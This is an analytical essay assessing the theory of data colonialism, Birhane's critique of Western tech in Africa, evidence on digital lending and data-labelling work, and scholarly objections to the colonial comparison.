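# Data colonialism: a critique of who builds AI and who benefits from it

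## What is data colonialism, and how is it supposed to work?

Data colonialism is the theory that companies practise a form of colonialism when they collect data about people. Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, use the term for the appropriation of human life, through data, as a resource for profit. They argue that this is a new phase of colonialism, comparable to the seizure of land that began in the Americas five centuries ago. Couldry and Mejias (2018) set out their version of the idea in *Data colonialism*, an article in the journal *Television & New Media*, and published the full argument a year later in a book, *The Costs of Connection*. Critics of the AI industry have since adopted the idea because AI companies build their systems from records of what people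 write, do and look at, and the people who supply those records rarely own any part of the systems.

Couldry and Mejias argue that everyday dealings with data are becoming colonial. They also argue that this new colonialism is preparing a new stage of capitalism, much as the old colonialism prepared the industrial stage. Both claims depend on a particular interpretation of history.

### The history behind the word

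From the end of the fifteenth century, European powers took other people's land, its resources, and the labour of those who lived there or whom slave traders brought there. Couldry and Mejias identify four features of this colonialism: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations, unequal distribution of the proceeds, and ideologies meant to justify all this. They find the same four features in the data industry.

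Couldry and Mejias give equal weight to colonialism's part in the rise of industrial capitalism. Marx had treated colonial plunder as "primitive accumulation", an early stage that capitalism left behind. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) side with historians who disagree, such as Sven Beckert, who puts slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history. In their book they also cite Eric Williams, who wrote that by 1750 hardly any trading or manufacturing town in England was unconnected with colonial trade, and that the profits were one of the main sources of capital for the Industrial Revolution. Plantations and factories existed side by side for a long time, and slave owners practised the exact accounting that people now associate with modern management. A data grab might now be financing the stage that follows industrial capitalism,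 much as the colonial land grab helped to finance industrial capitalism itself. Couldry and Mejias admit that this next stage is "as yet too new to reliably name", so this half of the argument is a forecast.

The theory also needs to explain how colonial power could survive the end of the empires. Couldry and Mejias draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who used the term "coloniality" for the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, borrow a shorter definition from another scholar, that coloniality is what survives colonialism. Quijano located it in the control of authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Couldry and Mejias make most use of his work on knowledge, in which he argued that Europeans had passed off one people's view of the world as universal reason. In *Making data colonialism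 liveable* (2019), they see the same claim to universality in the belief that the only path to knowledge is to collect and process data about all of human life.

### The mechanism, step by step

A small example in the book's preface illustrates the whole mechanism. After the Irish novelist Sally Rooney had a series of fainting spells, her doctors advised her to drink more water. She started using WaterMinder, an app that reminds users to drink and records how much they drink. Rooney wrote that software now handled "one of the essential functions of my body".

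Before a company can profit from thirst, someone has to turn drinking into a series of events that a phone can record. On its App Store page, WaterMinder offers a daily goal based on body weight, preset cup sizes that the user logs with one tap, reminders, achievements, and a way to share progress with friends. In the theory of data colonialism, a shopping list on paper is not data, but the same list in Google's Keep app is, because it sits in an outside infrastructure where a company can process it for profit. The theory's term for the social arrangements that make this possible is "data relations", which are relations between people and institutions set up so that data can be extracted and then sold or used for profit. Rooney entered into one when she installed WaterMinder.

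Couldry and Mejias think business writers get the order of events wrong when they call data the new oil. Oil is in the ground before anyone drills, but no record of Rooney's water drinking existed until a developer designed something to produce it. Comparing data to oil hides that design work and makes the record look like a natural deposit, though the summary of their own popular sequel, Mejias and Couldry's *Data grab* (2024), uses the slogan too. In 2019, one day after it was fined for privacy violations, Google suggested that data is more like sunlight. Couldry and Mejias consider this comparison worse, since sunlight has no owner and never runs out. They report that the legal scholar Julie Cohen makes the colonial parallel explicit by likening the treatment of data to *terra nullius*, the doctrine that certain land belonged to nobody and so was free for the taking. The doctrine fits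 a log of glasses of water because nobody owned such a thing before, so the company that gathers it faces no rival claimant.

**Obtaining consent.** Anyone who joins a platform accepts its terms of service, usually without reading them. *Colonised by data* (Pirogan, 2019) reports a lecture in which Couldry compared this with the *Requerimiento*, the proclamation demanding submission that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous people who could not understand its language. The reading gave the conquest a legal form. Both are rituals of agreement in which one side cannot know what it is agreeing to. Couldry himself said that nobody threatens app users with violence. Rooney could have deleted the app and kept a jug on her desk, so her water tracker is a weak example of this step. A platform that someone needs for work would be a stronger one. Proponents of the theory reply that one person's exit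 changes little, because the order they describe is society-wide.

To explain how taking something can turn into owning it, Couldry and Mejias draw on the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, even though he was nostalgic for the colonial order. Schmitt accepted that the conquests were not lawful in the ordinary sense. In his account, the conquerors destroyed the existing order, their hold on the land became the foundation of a new one, and their supposedly superior science gave them the right to it. He called the resulting title "effective occupation". Couldry and Mejias think data companies are partway through the same process. The companies already hold the data and promise better knowledge in return, while lawmakers argue mostly about the consequences. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, entitles people to know that a company is processing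 their data and why, but in their view it leaves continuous collection itself unchallenged.

Couldry and Mejias draw two practical conclusions from this that set them apart from most privacy reformers. They call the presence or absence of consent "beside the point", and they oppose schemes that would pay people for their data, because a sale would legitimize the taking of it.

A single record is worth almost nothing on its own. *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession* (Thatcher, O’Sullivan and Mahmoudi, 2016) gives the example of one photograph of a meal on Instagram, which is almost meaningless until someone links it to the user's past posts, contacts and movements, and to the same information about many other users. Firms then mine the linked records to identify individuals and their habits, divide customers into finer groups, target advertisements and make forecasts. Similarly,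 a company can combine a record of someone drinking a glass of water at three in the afternoon with her age, weight and location and the habits of a million other drinkers, and infer something about her health, or think that it can. An insurer or employer might then treat her differently because of a pattern found in millions of records, only one of which is hers. Couldry and Mejias stress that much of this data is not "about" anyone in particular, so a law that protects only personal data would prevent only part of the harm.

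The available evidence suggests that WaterMinder, the book's opening example, illustrates the rebuilding of a bodily function very well but hardly illustrates the trade in data. Its developer states on the App Store that the app may collect identifiers, usage data and diagnostics, none of it linked to the user's identity. The list does not include health data. The company sells subscriptions. These are the developer's own statements, and they describe the app in 2026, not the version Rooney installed before 2019.

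Two of its competitors fit the mechanism better. The maker of Waterdrop, a rival hydration app, declares that it may link health and fitness data to a user's identity and use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps and websites. The privacy policy of another rival, My Water, lists names, gender, geographic position and advertising identifiers among the data that the app or third parties collect. So some companies do follow the practice that the mechanism describes, though others selling nearly the same product apparently do not.

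**Concentrating the value.** Rooney gets her reminders, but on this account the lasting gain goes to whoever can pool records from millions of people. The authors use the term "social quantification sector" for the companies that turn everyday acts into data and profit from it. They include device makers such as Apple and Samsung, the builders of platforms such as Facebook and WeChat, data brokers such as Acxiom, and firms such as Netflix and Uber that could not run their services without data from social life. The group at the centre of this broad sector is much smaller. Vincent Obia's review of the book (2022) lists the authors' big five as Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

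AI enters at this last step, where, on this account, companies run algorithms over the pooled data and use the results to sell people's lives back to them as commodities. In *Digital colonialism*, an essay on American technology companies in the Global South (the poorer, mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), Kwet explains why the gains might keep concentrating. The company with the most and best data can build the best AI service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. That loop would favour the largest firms even if none of them broke a law or deceived a customer.

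Even if nothing bad ever happens to Rooney, and no insurer sees her record and no advertiser bothers her, Couldry and Mejias would still say that she had lost something. They argue that a person needs a certain space in order to be a self at all, which they call the minimal integrity of the self, and they think freedom and democracy depend on it. In their view, continuous tracking invades that space whether or not anybody misuses the results. This demanding view explains why they want to challenge collection itself, while most regulators want to govern use. It also means that showing a particular app to be harmless, or even helpful, does little to rebut their argument. A reader who thinks that a reminder to drink water is simply a good thing will probably disagree with them here.

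### Platforms, logistics and self-tracking

Couldry and Mejias do not think the problem began with social media. Their 2018 article distinguishes three ways of extracting data from human life.

Platforms are the most familiar way of collecting data. A platform owner builds a space where friends talk or drivers find passengers, and designs the software to record what they do there. Social life otherwise goes on much as before.

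Data-driven logistics is older and less visible. Managers use continuous flows of data to organise production across whole supply chains, and Couldry and Mejias trace this practice to tools such as relational databases, which businesses were using decades before social media existed. The "internet of things", meaning household devices and other objects that send data back to their makers, extends the same approach from production to what people do with products after they buy them. IBM promised that it could "liquify whole industries" in this way. Logistics matters to the argument because it suggests that data extraction has become the default way to run a company, and fixing Facebook or Google would not change that.

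The water app is an example of self-tracking, in which people measure their own steps, sleep or drinks using tools that a company provides. Rooney chose to do this on medical advice, but others have less choice. In the lecture that Pirogan reports, Couldry argued that people with few options are more likely to accept surveillance to get a job.

### Two colonial powers

Historical colonialism spread outward from Europe, whereas Couldry and Mejias describe data colonialism as having two poles, the United States and China. Each has its own platforms and data brokers and extracts data both at home and abroad, so a novelist in Ireland or an office worker in Shanghai can be subject to this extraction. Couldry and Mejias consider India important over the longer term. They also cite Chinese state policy, including the 2015 "Internet Plus" plan, as evidence that spreading data extraction is a government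 goal there as well as a commercial one.

Kwet thinks this gives China far too much credit. Citing the economist Sean Starrs, he puts the American share of profits at 76 per cent in IT software and services, against 10 per cent for China, and at 63 per cent in technology hardware, against 6 per cent. He adds that most Chinese technology companies dominate only inside China, with exceptions such as Huawei in 5G networks and TikTok in social media. The figures are some years old, but newer ones alone would not settle the matter, because the two sides define colonising differently. Profits abroad are a sensible test if it means dominating other nations, and by that test the United States is far ahead. But China also qualifies if colonising means appropriating human life anywhere, because of what Chinese companies do to people in their own country.

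### What the authors commit themselves to

Couldry and Mejias mean the word colonialism literally. "There is nothing metaphorical about the new era of coloniality", they write in the preface, and in the 2019 article they again say that they use the term "to name an actual reality". They argue that data extraction has the same function as the old colonialism. In both, somebody appropriates resources on a vast scale and rearranges human relations until the loss seems natural. They say that data extraction is not a new slavery, and they do not want to compare the detailed form or contents of the old colonialism with what technology companies do now. Their claim to be literal therefore depends on defining colonialism by its function, and most of their critics dispute whether that definition can support the claim.

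This literalness also distinguishes the thesis from related ideas. Thatcher and colleagues used the phrase "data colonialism" two years earlier, but they offered it as "one metaphor" for the unequal power between users and firms, and based their explanation on the geographer David Harvey's work on how capitalists accumulate by dispossessing others. Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" is, in Couldry and Mejias's reading, a recent and deviant form of American capitalism that reform could correct, whereas they see a shift in how all business operates, with five centuries of history behind it. Kwet defines "digital colonialism" as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory, which retains a territorial model of empire with the United States at its centre. Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2019) examines how digital innovation in humanitarian aid revives colonial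 dependency among refugees and other recipients. The "algorithmic coloniality" of Mohamed and colleagues builds explicitly on data colonialism but shifts the focus from gathering data to what algorithms then do, such as allocating resources or reinforcing discrimination. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane uses a separate term, "algorithmic colonization", for corporate control of African societies through imported AI and digital infrastructure.

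Couldry and Mejias say in the 2018 article that their argument is not specifically about the exploitation of labour, and they explain why in the book. Marx sometimes used "labour" so broadly that it covered all of life's activity, and a critic could stretch the word to include scrolling and chatting. But that would hide what Couldry and Mejias think is new, which is that companies now profit from activities that nobody involved regards as producing anything. People become raw material as well as workers. The book compares this to seed and manure, which were just part of how people lived with the land before they became inputs for capitalist production.

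Obia's review describes data relations as replacing labour relations, but Couldry and Mejias don't go that far. They describe data relations as a second pillar of the social order, alongside labour relations, and accept that the exploitation of workers continues. Still, their emphasis on data relations limits the theory's use against the AI industry. It explains what a company might gain from Rooney's glass of water, but much less about the person a company pays by the task to label the images that an AI system learns from.

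## Who does the work behind AI, and who gains from it?

While Couldry and Mejias write about people everywhere, Abeba Birhane focuses on Africa and on who controls the technology that Africans use. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that Western technology companies now dominate African societies much as colonial governments once did, partly through AI. She writes very little there about the people who prepare data for AI systems, so evidence about their situation has to come from other sources.

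### Birhane's argument

Colonial governments relied mainly on force, while the companies Birhane has in mind, such as Facebook, Google and Uber, rely on controlling the infrastructure through which people communicate and do business. She thinks both sought wealth by controlling social and political life. She admits that the line between governments and companies is fuzzy, and one of her own cases, Kenya's national biometric ID, is a government project. She worries that minorities there who have long struggled to get birth certificates could not enrol and would become stateless.

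Birhane's example of how a company acquires this kind of power is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping population density across most of Africa, using satellite images, population data and computer vision. She borrows Shoshana Zuboff's account of conquest by declaration, in which a newcomer invents a legal justification, declares a claim, and gets institutions to treat it as settled. In her view, Facebook appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. Its talk of humanitarian aid and of "connecting the unconnected" reminded her of colonial officials who were sure they knew what other people needed. Her complaint would stand even if the map were accurate and relief agencies found it useful, which also makes it hard to test. Someone who cares mostly about whether aid arrives will probably judge the map more favorably.

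Birhane then argues that imported systems are often poorly suited to local problems. Her clearest example is mammography, which helps to reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries. But a comparative study she cites found it ineffective in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, have more advanced disease when they seek care, and have fewer treatments available. Physical examination works better for these patients. Mammography isn't AI, so this is an argument by analogy. An AI diagnostic system built around European patients might well fail in Lagos for similar reasons, but someone would have to show that for each system.

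Birhane also argues that dependence on imports stunts local products. Her evidence is that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, while local developers mostly write add-ons for foreign packages. This is weak evidence of causation, since a small software industry could as easily cause the imports as result from them. Her case is stronger on physical infrastructure. In a later paper, she and the artist Esther Mwema examined two undersea internet cables, Alphabet's Equiano and Meta's 2Africa. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), which publicised the paper, these projects let the two companies own infrastructure that carries up to 95 per cent of Africa's internet traffic. That figure is an upper limit, not a measured share, but a country can't easily replace an undersea cable with a local product. Mwema and Birhane want African states to have regulatory authority over the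 cables.

Birhane's last major case is Johannesburg, where the company Vumacam runs a private network of "smart" cameras and stores the footage centrally. Drawing on Kwet's reporting, she writes that the people the software flags for unusual behaviour are mostly Black, and most often manual workers such as builders. She compares this with the passbooks the apartheid state used to control where Black South Africans could go. Vumacam is South African, so the case supports her point about old prejudices in new software much better than her point about Western domination.

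Birhane says explicitly that she objects to "a particular business model" and not to AI technology, even when Westerners developed it. She praises a machine learning model from a Kenyan researcher, Wayua, and her team that diagnoses disease in cassava plants early, and she would like better data on gender inequality in Ethiopia. Her argument therefore depends on what the business model does to people, which other researchers have measured most carefully in lending.

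### Does digital lending profit from poverty?

Branch and Tala, two of the most prominent loan apps in Kenya, have their headquarters in California. Such apps score applicants who have no credit history by analysing data from their phones, including where they go and what they browse. Birhane argues that the industry profits from keeping the poorest people in perpetual debt and sends the proceeds abroad.

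She supports the second half of that claim with the ownership of Safaricom, the Kenyan telephone company that runs the mobile money service M-PESA. By her figures, Britain's Vodafone held 40 per cent, the Kenyan government 35 per cent, and mostly wealthy foreign investors the rest. Safaricom's 2019 profit of US$620 million went towards dividends. But on those figures, the Kenyan state received more than a third of any dividend.

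Foreign ownership of Safaricom has grown since, at least for now. On 30 June, Vodacom (2026), South Africa's largest network operator, completed a purchase that raised its stake from 35 to 55 per cent, including 15 per cent bought from the Kenyan government. In September Kenya's High Court declared the government's sale void. The judges found that information had been concealed and that there had been too little public participation, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. They also had national-security concerns about foreign control. Mawson (2026), in *Vodacom's $1.6bn Safaricom stake heads to appeal*, reports that the shares and the money stay where they are until the Court of Appeal decides. The judges' concerns are close to Birhane's, but companies do not seem to have replaced the state here, since a government chose to sell and a court tried to stop it.

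Whether the services hurt their users depends on the service. Mobile money, which lets people send and store cash by phone, has a good record. Safaricom profits from the poor customers who use its M-PESA service in Kenya, but those customers gain too. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion*, a review of 28 randomised evaluations that also draws on other studies, includes an estimate that M-PESA lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2 per cent of the total, out of poverty. When their incomes suddenly fell, Kenyans without mobile money cut consumption by 7 per cent, while users did not cut theirs, because relatives and friends could send help cheaply. These Kenyan results come from natural comparisons rather than experiments, but a randomised trial in Mozambique also found that households spent considerably more after mobile money arrived.

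Credit is the harder case. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of digital loans, run with a lender in Nigeria. The lender approved a random half of the applicants in the trial regardless of credit score, and the researchers surveyed people about three months later. The average first loan was about US$15, due after 28 days, at 15 to 22 per cent interest a month. Approval noticeably improved people's subjective well-being, mostly by reducing depression, and had no large effect in either direction on income or spending. Some 94 per cent said they did not regret borrowing. However, 23 per cent of borrowers defaulted at least once, and the analysis covers only 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial. The follow-up period was also short for detecting perpetual debt.

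In *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result from Kenya. They studied a lender that had randomly approved some applicants its scoring model would have rejected. These borrowers later reported 20.8 per cent higher monthly income than similar people who got no loan, and were 23.5 per cent more likely to have work. Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?* identifies the lender as Tala, one of the two apps Birhane criticises by name.

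The income figure deserves some caution because Chen and colleagues could observe income only when borrowers applied for another loan, so those ruined by their first loan were less likely to be counted. A check using data the app collected automatically gave similar results, but that data covers transactions and travel, not income. Even-Tov himself warned, in Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans' financial health despite shortfalls*, that the findings come from a single lender and that other lenders engage in predatory practices.

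The best evidence for Birhane's suspicion comes from *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023), which found no harm on average. It compared people just above and just below the credit score that qualified them for a loan from Airtel, a telephone company in Malawi. Those just above were more satisfied with their finances. But the fee on a loan of 1,000 kwacha, about US$1.40, rises from 100 kwacha if the borrower repays within 15 days to 225 if the payment is one day late, and to 325 after another 15 days. Airtel's published terms gave the first late charge as 2.5 per cent instead of the actual 12.5 per cent, and the researchers discovered this only when they saw the loan records. Borrowers failed to repay 62 per cent of the loans on time, and the customers who paid late were the most profitable.

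So a lender can earn more from a customer's mistake than from her success, even where the average customer benefits slightly. *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a 2024 synthesis by Innovations for Poverty Action, is consistent with this. It found no economic gain for the average borrower, a modest rise in well-being and no measured harm, but also plenty of descriptive evidence of overcharging, debt stress and predatory collection.

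Later Kenyan figures are worrying. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024) puts default rates at 16.6 per cent, up from 10.7 per cent in 2021. Mwanaspoti's *Borrowers fail to repay 83pc of digital loans below Sh1,000* puts the rate at 83 per cent for digital loans under roughly US$8. Rules from 2022 forbid lenders to blacklist people over debts that small, and some lenders responded by raising their minimum loan above the limit, which lets them keep threatening borrowers with blacklisting. These figures don't show that the loans caused the distress, because people in trouble are also more likely to borrow. On the whole, Birhane is right that lenders profit from poverty, and in Malawi partly by hiding the price. The stronger claim, that they do it by trapping the poorest in permanent debt, doesn't fit what the trials found for typical borrowers. Nobody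 has yet followed borrowers for long enough, or studied the worst lenders closely enough, to rule it out for a minority.

### A family of data workers

AI companies need workers because many systems learn from examples that a person has labelled. This data work is usually piecework done through online platforms. Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, an excerpt from his book *Platform Extractivism*, draws on interviews with 38 data workers and on analyses of web traffic and the instructions that platforms give to annotators. Most of the workers he encountered were in Venezuela, where the economy had collapsed before the pandemic began.

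One family emigrated to Colombia but returned home when the pandemic destroyed both parents' livelihoods. The father, Rogelio, was a computer science teacher who had been selling goods in the street. A friend told them about two platforms, Hive and Remotasks, which paid in US dollars. Their 13-year-old son opened the first account, labelled cars, signs and roads on an old computer that the government had given to schoolchildren, and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio then made just over US$2 on his first day, and soon all four family members were working.

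The family's best day came in December 2020, when they earned US$20 labeling objects in footage of apartments for a better-paid task called "Beast Mode". If the whole family worked that day, that comes to US$5 each. A few weeks later the pay had dropped sharply, and Beast Mode disappeared. By the summer of 2021 the family could no longer make US$5 a week on Hive, the minimum for withdrawing money, and had to look for something else.

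Venezuela's legal minimum wage at the time was worth only a few dollars a month, so one day of Beast Mode paid more than a month of formal work at that wage. The family told Posada that they were grateful for the income and the opportunity. An economist could reasonably say that the platforms made them better off and that closing the platforms would have been cruel. Posada's reply, in effect, is that the platforms depended on the crisis that made such pay attractive. Both can be true, since they differ over whether to compare a wage with what the worker could earn elsewhere or with what the client could afford to pay. The pay also changed without warning and the family had nobody to bargain with, which neither comparison captures. As Posada put it in Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), "the algorithm here is the manager." Some of the Venezuelans earned as little as 50 cents an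 hour, and most did not know who they were working for or why.

### From street scenes to legal opinions

Much of the market has shifted to expert work since Rogelio's family labelled road signs. AI companies now want doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult examples and judge a model's answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's comparison of advertised rates for roles open to US residents, listed US$300 an hour at Surge AI for work in law, medicine and finance. The lowest-paying platform in the same category offered US$24, which is still 48 times the lowest Venezuelan rate. However, the two figures are years apart and cover different skills, and an advertised rate doesn't show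 how many hours a worker will get.

Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that underpaid Kenyans still do the older work of training and moderation for AI companies, including for sex chatbots, and that some have organised as the Data Labelers Association. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), the Dutch research group SOMO describes such work across the global industry as essential but largely precarious and invisible.

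Data workers' complaints are fairly consistent, and low pay is only part of them. The US workers who contributed to the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* value flexible, accessible work, but complain about unpaid training, waiting for tasks, unclear evaluation standards and losing access to work. The Venezuelan family's complaints are similar, though wages in the United States are much higher. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Posada's argument that gig-style conditions now reach even doctors and lawyers. If he is right, geography explains a lot about who gets 50 cents and who gets US$300, but much less about who can lose their job overnight.

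### Two different wrongs

Underpaid labelling and the unpaid collection of data are different wrongs, though critics often group them together. Beast Mode illustrates the difference. If the people who lived in those apartments never agreed to let a company use the footage, the company took something from them without payment or real consent. Rogelio's family did agree, and the platform paid them, so their complaint is about the terms of the job.

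The remedies also differ. Paying the family ten times as much would do much to fix their problem but would not help the residents. The residents would benefit if the footage were deleted, but the family would then have no work. Couldry and Mejias's objection to paying people for their data also does not apply to annotators, because paying a worker properly does not legitimise underpaying her. These differences are a good reason for their 2018 article to have set labour aside.

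By 2024, Couldry and Mejias were separating data from labour less sharply, at least when presenting their idea to a general audience. In its description of their book *Data Grab*, the publisher accuses technology companies of grabbing our data and "exploiting our labour and connections". The word "our" groups readers with paid data workers, though most readers have never labelled an image for money. In their blog post *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities*, Couldry and Mejias (2024) return to the capture of lives "in all their aspects" and ask how it worsens inequality between people.

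The journalist Karen Hao connects the two more directly in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. She compares AI companies to empires, which claimed resources that were not theirs and exploited the labour of the people they subjugated. In her account, the resources include artists' and writers' work and the data people post online, and the labour includes that of annotators in poorer countries. Posada makes a related connection through "extractivism", a Latin American term for economies that export raw materials for others' benefit. Both writers link the cases by who gains. This gives annotators and the people whose data companies take a reasonable basis for an alliance, as long as nobody assumes that a victory for one group would settle the other's claim.

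### Who owns the computers and who uses them

The gains are concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters the researchers could identify, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that companies' share of this power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Birhane's claim that corporations are displacing states looks stronger here than in the case of Safaricom. Revenue is probably concentrated in a similar way, since American companies sell most of the leading commercial models and receive most of the fees that customers abroad pay.

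AI use is spread more widely than ownership, though still unevenly. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North were using generative AI, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South. Wealth alone does not explain how countries rank, since the rate was 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and about 28 per cent in the United States, where the companies are based. One in seven working-age people in the poorer countries is still a large number, and presumably most of them find these tools useful.

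People in poorer countries can also benefit from AI without using a chatbot. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo sent emergency payments to people's phones and used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone data to find those who needed the money most. J-PAL reports that this helped target the aid more precisely. Tala uses a similar method to score borrowers, but the people selected in Togo did not have to repay the money.

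## Does the comparison with colonialism hold?

Someone could accept everything about the loan fees, the labelling wages and the concentration of computing power, and still think colonialism is the wrong word for it. Most of the scholars who have made this objection to Couldry and Mejias are also critical of the big technology companies. They disagree about whether the comparison explains anything, and about what people should do if it doesn't.

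### Colonialism without armies

The most obvious difference is violence. Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, write that colonialism is "unthinkable without violence", meaning the takeover of lands and people by physical force. They agree that data companies treat people as resources and use underhand techniques to do so, but no standing army backs those techniques. They also think that comparing terms of service with the *Requerimiento* goes too far, because religious conversion was never optional in the way that joining a platform is. They prefer the term "data extractivism", which is similar to Posada's term and describes the exploitation without implying a conquest.

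Couldry and Mejias accept the difference but dispute what it means. They argue that colonial methods always varied, and that law and supposedly scientific data collection took over from physical force as colonial relations developed. In their view, the constant was an outlook that gave a few people a claim to the whole world's resources. Mejias had made a similar point in BigDataSur's *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* (2019), where he identified dispossession as the historical function of colonialism. The two also attribute the absence of soldiers to the fact that data colonialism builds on more than two centuries of capitalism. Presumably people who already live by contracts and markets don't need to be forced into them.

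The point about colonialism's varied methods is weaker than it looks. Colonial courts and land registries worked because an army had already taken the land and could come back, whereas no army backs WaterMinder, an app that tracks how much water people drink.

The appeal to function has a different problem. A farmer who loses her field can no longer farm it, but someone whose data a company copies still has the life that the data describes. Data collection is therefore literally dispossession only if tracking takes away something else, which for Couldry and Mejias is the minimal integrity of the self. The case is easier to make for artists, because a model trained on their work may compete with them and reduce their income. For readers who don't accept the idea about the self, the reply to Segura and Waisbord supports only the narrower claim that companies treat human life as theirs to take,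 much as colonisers treated land.

### One theory for the whole world

Segura and Waisbord also doubt that companies want everybody's data. In 2015 only 54.4 per cent of people in Latin America used the internet, and access had expanded mostly among the better-off. They argue that companies determined to extract everyone's data would have connected the rest. Latin American states had also never built the large systems for gathering information about their populations that helped data companies grow in the North.

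Couldry and Mejias call this an important point about how unevenly data colonialism may spread. But they note that China went through intense datafication in less than half a century, and that American companies are building the missing connections, for example through Facebook's Free Basics programme. Segura and Waisbord's own figures support this reply, since the cost of a basic broadband connection had fallen from about 18 per cent of average monthly income to 2 per cent by 2015. Still, neglecting people until they become cheap to reach is what one would expect of companies that want to make money, which is a problem for a theory that is supposed to add something to an account of capitalism.

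Couldry and Mejias summarise the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", in which any unequal relation between countries counts as neocolonial. Casilli also saw a kind of orientalism in crude uses of the term, because they treat formerly colonised countries as victims who can't act for themselves. Calzati (2020) argues in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* that Couldry and Mejias's theory is essentialist because it treats colonialism, the data industry and the self as if each had one fixed nature, and neglects their material history, especially where China is concerned.

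Couldry and Mejias reply that they are only pointing out that the promoters of Big Data claim their methods are valid everywhere. They distinguish this from assuming that those methods play out identically everywhere, and they find it "curious" that anyone should see pointing out the claim as itself a colonising move.

The distinction is sound, but it is a better reply to Casilli than to Calzati. If the theory is about what companies aspire to, it can still hold when Kenyan judges or Brazilian regulators stop them. But the distinction doesn't show that a hydration app's maker, a data broker and a Chinese platform share one aspiration. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since a failed attempt to collect data is as good a sign of ambition as a successful one.

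In *Uneven development*, Halpern accepts that colonial logics still shape data systems, though not always directly, but she wants researchers to trace how particular colonial institutions and archives did this instead of drawing broad analogies between empires and platforms. By that stricter standard, Birhane's comparison of Johannesburg's cameras with apartheid passbooks is a promising start, but someone would still have to document how the passbooks led to the cameras.

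### How decolonial is the theory?

A different criticism comes from scholars who take decolonial thought seriously. In *Against decolonial reductionism*, Milan and Treré (2024) warn against a trend of invoking decolonial ideas without fully committing to putting them into practice. They recommend fairly modest changes to academic life, such as publishing in more languages, writing for the public and mentoring.

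One could raise a similar worry about data colonialism. Couldry and Mejias often cite Quijano on Europe's claim to universal reason, but their theory is mostly about the extraction of resources, and their 2021 article discusses the colonisers' justifications last when it lists the advantages of a decolonial approach. A liberal reader could absorb everything they write about extraction and conclude that the world needs better privacy laws, without ever asking what kind of knowledge a data company produces.

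The same article contains a fair answer to this objection. Couldry and Mejias treat the imposition of one people's outlook, and the appropriation it excuses, as the core of colonialism, and they say that every struggle over data must also be a struggle over knowledge. *Data grab* gives the example of Hiku Media, a project through which Māori people record their own language and traditions on their own terms, according to Arun's (2025) review of the book, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*. The objection is therefore about emphasis. It matters for choosing a remedy, but a company may have taken something unfairly even if its critics have misread Quijano.

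### What a dataset does to people

Arun's own main criticism is of the metaphor in the book's title. Comparing data to land suggests that data has a raw form, though she is sure the authors know it doesn't, and their objections to the oil slogan support this. But she thinks they blame "AI and its algorithms" for putting people into disadvantageous categories when the dataset has often done so already. A form with two boxes for gender misdescribes some people who fill it in before any algorithm runs. Arun sees recording data as more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than like stealing its land.

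Couldry and Mejias briefly discuss how discriminatory datasets produce discriminatory algorithms, and in 2021 they raised the possibility that data extraction will create new divisions between people as well as extend inherited racism. Arun's correction still seems right, and accepting it would change little in their argument. It may even strengthen the comparison, because colonial rulers relied on race science and racial classification to decide who could exploit whom. The correction is a bigger problem for the idea that data extraction is simple theft, because deleting a stolen record does little for someone whom an insurer or employer has already put in the wrong category.

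She also finds Couldry and Mejias too optimistic about the law. Law made slavery and the colonial land grab possible, and today contract law and trade secrets let companies keep exclusive control of the data they gather. Here too, the historical parallel is closer than Couldry and Mejias suggest.

### Middlemen, pleasures and pensions

The historian Quinn Slobodian (2026) makes the most thorough challenge so far to the comparison, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He thinks the word "empire" adds little to the analysis of corporate power, and that the writers who use it have an oversimplified picture of what empires were like. He accepts that the word can mobilise people, and he welcomes the questions about power, land and energy that have come with it. He thinks these are better questions than those about brainwashing, which mostly occupied the industry's critics after Edward Snowden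 revealed the extent of mass surveillance in 2013.

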